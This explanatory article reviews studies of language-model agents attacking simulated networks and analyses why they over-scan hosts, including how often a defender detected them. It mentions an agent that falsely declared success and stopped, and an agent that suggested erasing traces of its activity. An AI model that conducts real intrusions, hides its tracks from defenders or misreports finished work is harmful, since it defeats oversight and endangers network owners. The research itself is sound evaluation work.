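After each action, the agent receives an updated record of the networks, hosts and services it knows, the hosts it controls and the data it has found. Unlike some of the agents in StochNASim, it therefore doesn't have to remember successful scans. But the record doesn't include scans that found nothing.

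Every action deducts 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. Finding a host earns nothing. If the optional defender detects the attacker, the attack ends with a loss of 50 points. (A version from 2026 also has a 10-point penalty for failure.)

The agent can act only on things in its record, so it has to discover services as well as hosts. It has to scan for a service before exploiting it, so it can't skip the scan and try exploits in turn. Even an attacker with a complete map would need two scans. The shortest possible attack has five actions, one of each kind, and scores 95 points.

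An attacker without a map needs more actions. Suppose it knows which network contains the five servers, but the data could be on any of the five. Examining a server takes three actions, and the attacker will examine three servers on average. The total is 11 actions, including the network scan and the final copy, and six of them are needed only because the attacker doesn't know where the data is.

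### GPT-4 and human players

Rigaki and colleagues used a small network with five servers and one office computer, and a full network with four more office computers. Their main language-model agent follows a design called ReAct, in which the model reasons about the situation before choosing an action. They compared it with agents that acted at random and with Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action in each situation. The Q-learning agent trained for 50,000 attacks and also had the advantage of fixed addresses, whereas the language model faced new ones in every attack.

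| Agent (limit of 60 actions) | Small network | Full network | Full network with defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13% won | 19% | 2% |
| Random, never repeating an action | 55% | 41% | 10% |
| Q-learning | 67% | 59% | 71% |
| GPT-4 with ReAct | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Judging from its scores, GPT-4 took an average of about 17 actions in the small network. Eight people who played it in 22 informal sessions averaged 17.7, even though they could learn some patterns from one game to the next. The similarity suggests that much of the searching was due to the problem rather than a peculiarity of language models.

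In the full network, GPT-4 needed about 23 actions, about six more than in the smaller one. An attacker with no clues would also need six more, because it would have to examine an average of five hosts out of nine instead of three out of five. But Rigaki and colleagues don't break down the extra actions, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 used them on the additional office computers.

The defender makes broad scanning much riskier because it may end the attack if the agent runs too many scans in a row or uses one type of action too often. Rigaki and colleagues noticed that the GPT-4 agent sometimes scanned all the hosts for services in a breadth-first search, which could trigger the defender. In the full network, the defender detected the GPT-4 agent in 43% of attacks, compared with 25% for Q-learning.

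The Q-learning agent had trained against the defender and could learn from being caught. The language model didn't learn between attacks, and its instructions weren't designed to help it avoid detection. It therefore had no information that a series of scans could make the attack fail. Stratosphere IPS's *Exploring LLMs for Cybersecurity*, which describes a later extension of this work, reports a success rate of up to 53.3% in the hardest scenario with a defender.

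### What the instructions encouraged

The instructions in *Out of the Cage* forbid repeating actions or scanning the same network twice. They also direct the agent to exploit the services it knows, "find data in all controlled hosts", and send that data to the external server one item at a time. They don't mention the deduction for each action.

They also do not identify the data the agent needs. After the agent sends an item, it can tell that the item was wrong only because the attack continues. The agent therefore searched many hosts partly because it was instructed to and partly because searching was a reasonable response to missing information.

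The agent's program also added a comment to its list of recent actions, marking an action as helpful if it had changed the record. Discovering a worthless host therefore counted as much as discovering the right one. Rigaki and colleagues call this a form of intrinsic reward. It resembles a discovery reward expressed in words, but they didn't test whether removing it would reduce scanning.

Changing the instructions had a clearer effect in CyberBattleSim, where the agent had to find and take over every computer in a chain. In early tests, the agent sometimes found all but the last computer, declared success and refused to continue. The researchers then told it that the network had more than 20 computers, although it had only 11, and this kept the agent searching.

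With the new instructions, GPT-4 won all ten runs in an average of 31 actions. A trained DQN agent averaged 22.3, and the minimum was 22. GPT-4's nine extra actions can't have been spent probing nodes off the path, because a chain has none.

An agent may also have to explore widely to score well, as in C-CyberBattleSim. *DefenderBench* (2025) turns CyberBattleSim into a text game and scores language models by the share of all hosts they take over.

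### One network with different addresses

*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* reports a newer comparison in NetSecGame. The network has five office computers, five servers and an external server. A firewall lets the office computers reach only three of the servers. The researchers made six versions of the network that differed only in their addresses. They trained agents on five versions and tested them on the sixth, with a limit of 100 actions.

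The ReAct agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with no additional training. It received the current record and its last ten actions with their results. In a second design, LLM-BERT, the same model analysed the situation, but smaller models trained on ReAct's attacks chose the action.

| Agent | Attacks won | Average actions, all attacks | Average actions, wins only |
|---|---|---|---|
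| ReAct | 95% | 31 | 28 |
| Q-learning with general descriptions instead of addresses | 66% | 67 | 50 |
| LLM-BERT | 52% | 58 | 29 |
| MAML, which could continue learning on the test network | 40% | 85 | 62 |
| Random | 6% | 98 | Not reported |
| DQN, two versions | 2–3% | 98–99 | 10–15 |
| Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML | 3% | 99 | 58 |
| DDQN, a variant of DQN | 0% | 100 | None |

The study doesn't report how many hosts each agent mapped. But to train LLM-BERT, the researchers collected 890 of ReAct's wins on the first five versions and kept only the actions that had changed the record. Dividing their totals by the number of wins gives a rough picture of its search:

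| Action | Average per win | Minimum with a complete map |
|---|---|---|
| Network scan | 1.8 | 1 |
| Service scan | 3.5 | 1 |
| Exploit | 3.3 | 1 |
| Data search | 3.8 | 1 |
| Data copy | 2.4 | 1 |

The agent probed more hosts than an attacker with a map would need to, but it didn't examine the whole network. There were nine internal hosts besides the computer it started on, and its successful service scans covered three or four of them. That is close to the average of three servers an attacker would examine if the data could be on any of the five. The agent also took over nearly as many hosts as it had successfully scanned, so it wasn't scanning many hosts and then leaving them alone.

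These figures leave out repeated scans, scans that found nothing and every failed attack, so they understate the total amount of scanning.

The number of productive actions per win also varied between versions, from about 9 to 19, even though the instructions and the structure of the network were the same. The variation may arise because the agent tends to try networks and hosts in the order they appear, which may depend on their addresses. The researchers suggest a similar effect to explain why ReAct's wins followed a different pattern over time in the sixth version.

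ReAct's wins on that sixth version took 28 actions on average. If 9 to 19 of those were productive, as in the other versions, about a third to two-thirds of its actions added nothing to the record.

### Repeated scans

An agent that repeats a scan does more scanning but discovers no more of the network. ReAct lost 13 of its 263 test attacks, 12 of them because it used up its allowance of invalid actions. It also repeated itself more often in the attacks it lost. LLM-BERT showed the same pattern.

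Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because in the 2023 experiments GPT-3.5 often repeated actions that its instructions listed as already taken. With the ReAct design, it won only 33% of attacks in the small network, while GPT-4, which also had this information, won 100%.

Further training can reduce such mistakes without eliminating them. For *Hackphyr* (2024), Rigaki, Catania and Garcia trained a small language model on examples of good actions in NetSecGame. The model won 94% of attacks in simpler scenarios without a defender, according to Stratosphere IPS's *AI Attackers in Your Pocket* (2025). A later version of their study, *Building Adaptative and Transparent Cyber Agents with Local Language Models* (2025), reports win rates above 85% in simpler scenarios and 23–50% in more complex ones.

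When Hackphyr failed, it often got stuck in a long series of service scans. Stratosphere IPS compares this to "decision inertia", in which a person keeps choosing a safe, familiar action, and recommends better memory. Better memory may help, but Hackphyr already received a list of recent actions and a record of the services it had found. Service scans may also have become its default because they are a normal early step in the attacks it learned from.

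Trained agents can get stuck in the same way. On the unfamiliar addresses, DQN, DDQN and Reptile spent most of their time on reconnaissance and usually ran out of actions. DDQN had trained with a large discovery reward. Any action that changed the record earned 4.9 points after scaling, about a third as much as the winning action. But an action that changed nothing lost about 5 points, so the scoring should have discouraged repetition. The researchers instead attribute the repetition to the agent's failure to recognise the same situation under new addresses.

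The random agent's early actions are also mostly scans, because it must find a service before it can exploit it or copy data. A large share of scans among an agent's early actions is therefore not evidence that it prefers to scan.

### Larger simulated ranges

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 hosts. The strongest existing system it tested, in which the model wrote its own commands, reached a valuable host or file in only three of the networks.

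Singer and colleagues compared this system's actions with reference solutions for some of the networks. They classified 47–90% of its tasks as irrelevant, depending on the model and the network, including guessing passwords and attacking services that had no usable weakness. A task counted as relevant only if a successful attack required it, so even a sensible search in the wrong place would count as irrelevant. They don't report what share of these tasks were scans or how many hosts the agents mapped.

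The systems may have learned some irrelevant actions from human security writing. PentestGPT, another system in the comparison, often suggested erasing traces of its activity from the attacker's own machine. This served no purpose because the tests had no defender, but it's a common step in accounts of real intrusions. Human attackers also commonly scan everything before attacking. I think imitation is a plausible cause of both behaviours, but the evidence is weak, since the systems' prompts could also have encouraged them.

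There is better evidence that agents had trouble keeping track of results. In one attack, the model issued 108 commands and accumulated about 54,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of text. A single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. Singer and colleagues think such long histories probably make it harder for a model to follow a plan.

The researchers' own system, Incalmo, stores discoveries in a database. The model chooses broad tasks, such as scanning a network or taking over a host, and other programs carry them out. The model can query the database for the hosts it has found and the routes that look possible. With Incalmo, the model reached a valuable host or file in 37 of the 40 networks.

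Singer and colleagues tested the value of the record by removing the model's access to it while leaving the other programs' access in place. In a set of ten networks, Incalmo succeeded in one to five more when the model had access, depending on the model. The paper doesn't report whether the record reduced scanning. The record also didn't always prevent repetition, since in one attack a smaller model that had it took over all 15 external web servers twice and lost 35 minutes.

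Even with a good record, an agent may have to take over a host to find out whether it's useful. In one example, Incalmo found vulnerable web servers and took one over, but it didn't help. It then took over another, which held passwords for the target databases.

Incalmo's agents sometimes explored too little. Some stopped after reaching one valuable host or file, although a query would have revealed more routes. The three networks in which Incalmo failed required scans from both outside and inside the network, and the models did not seem to account for how a scan's results depend on where it starts.

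Newer models can complete longer attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second cyber range in three of ten attempts. AISI measures progress by the number of steps completed, which doesn't show how many unnecessary hosts a model scanned.

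Incalmo's database contains only what the agent has found itself, so results from Incalmo don't show how giving the agent a map would change its search. A complete map would remove the uncertainty about where to go. If an agent with such a map still scanned off-path hosts, the more likely cause would be its instructions, its habits or its difficulty in using earlier results.
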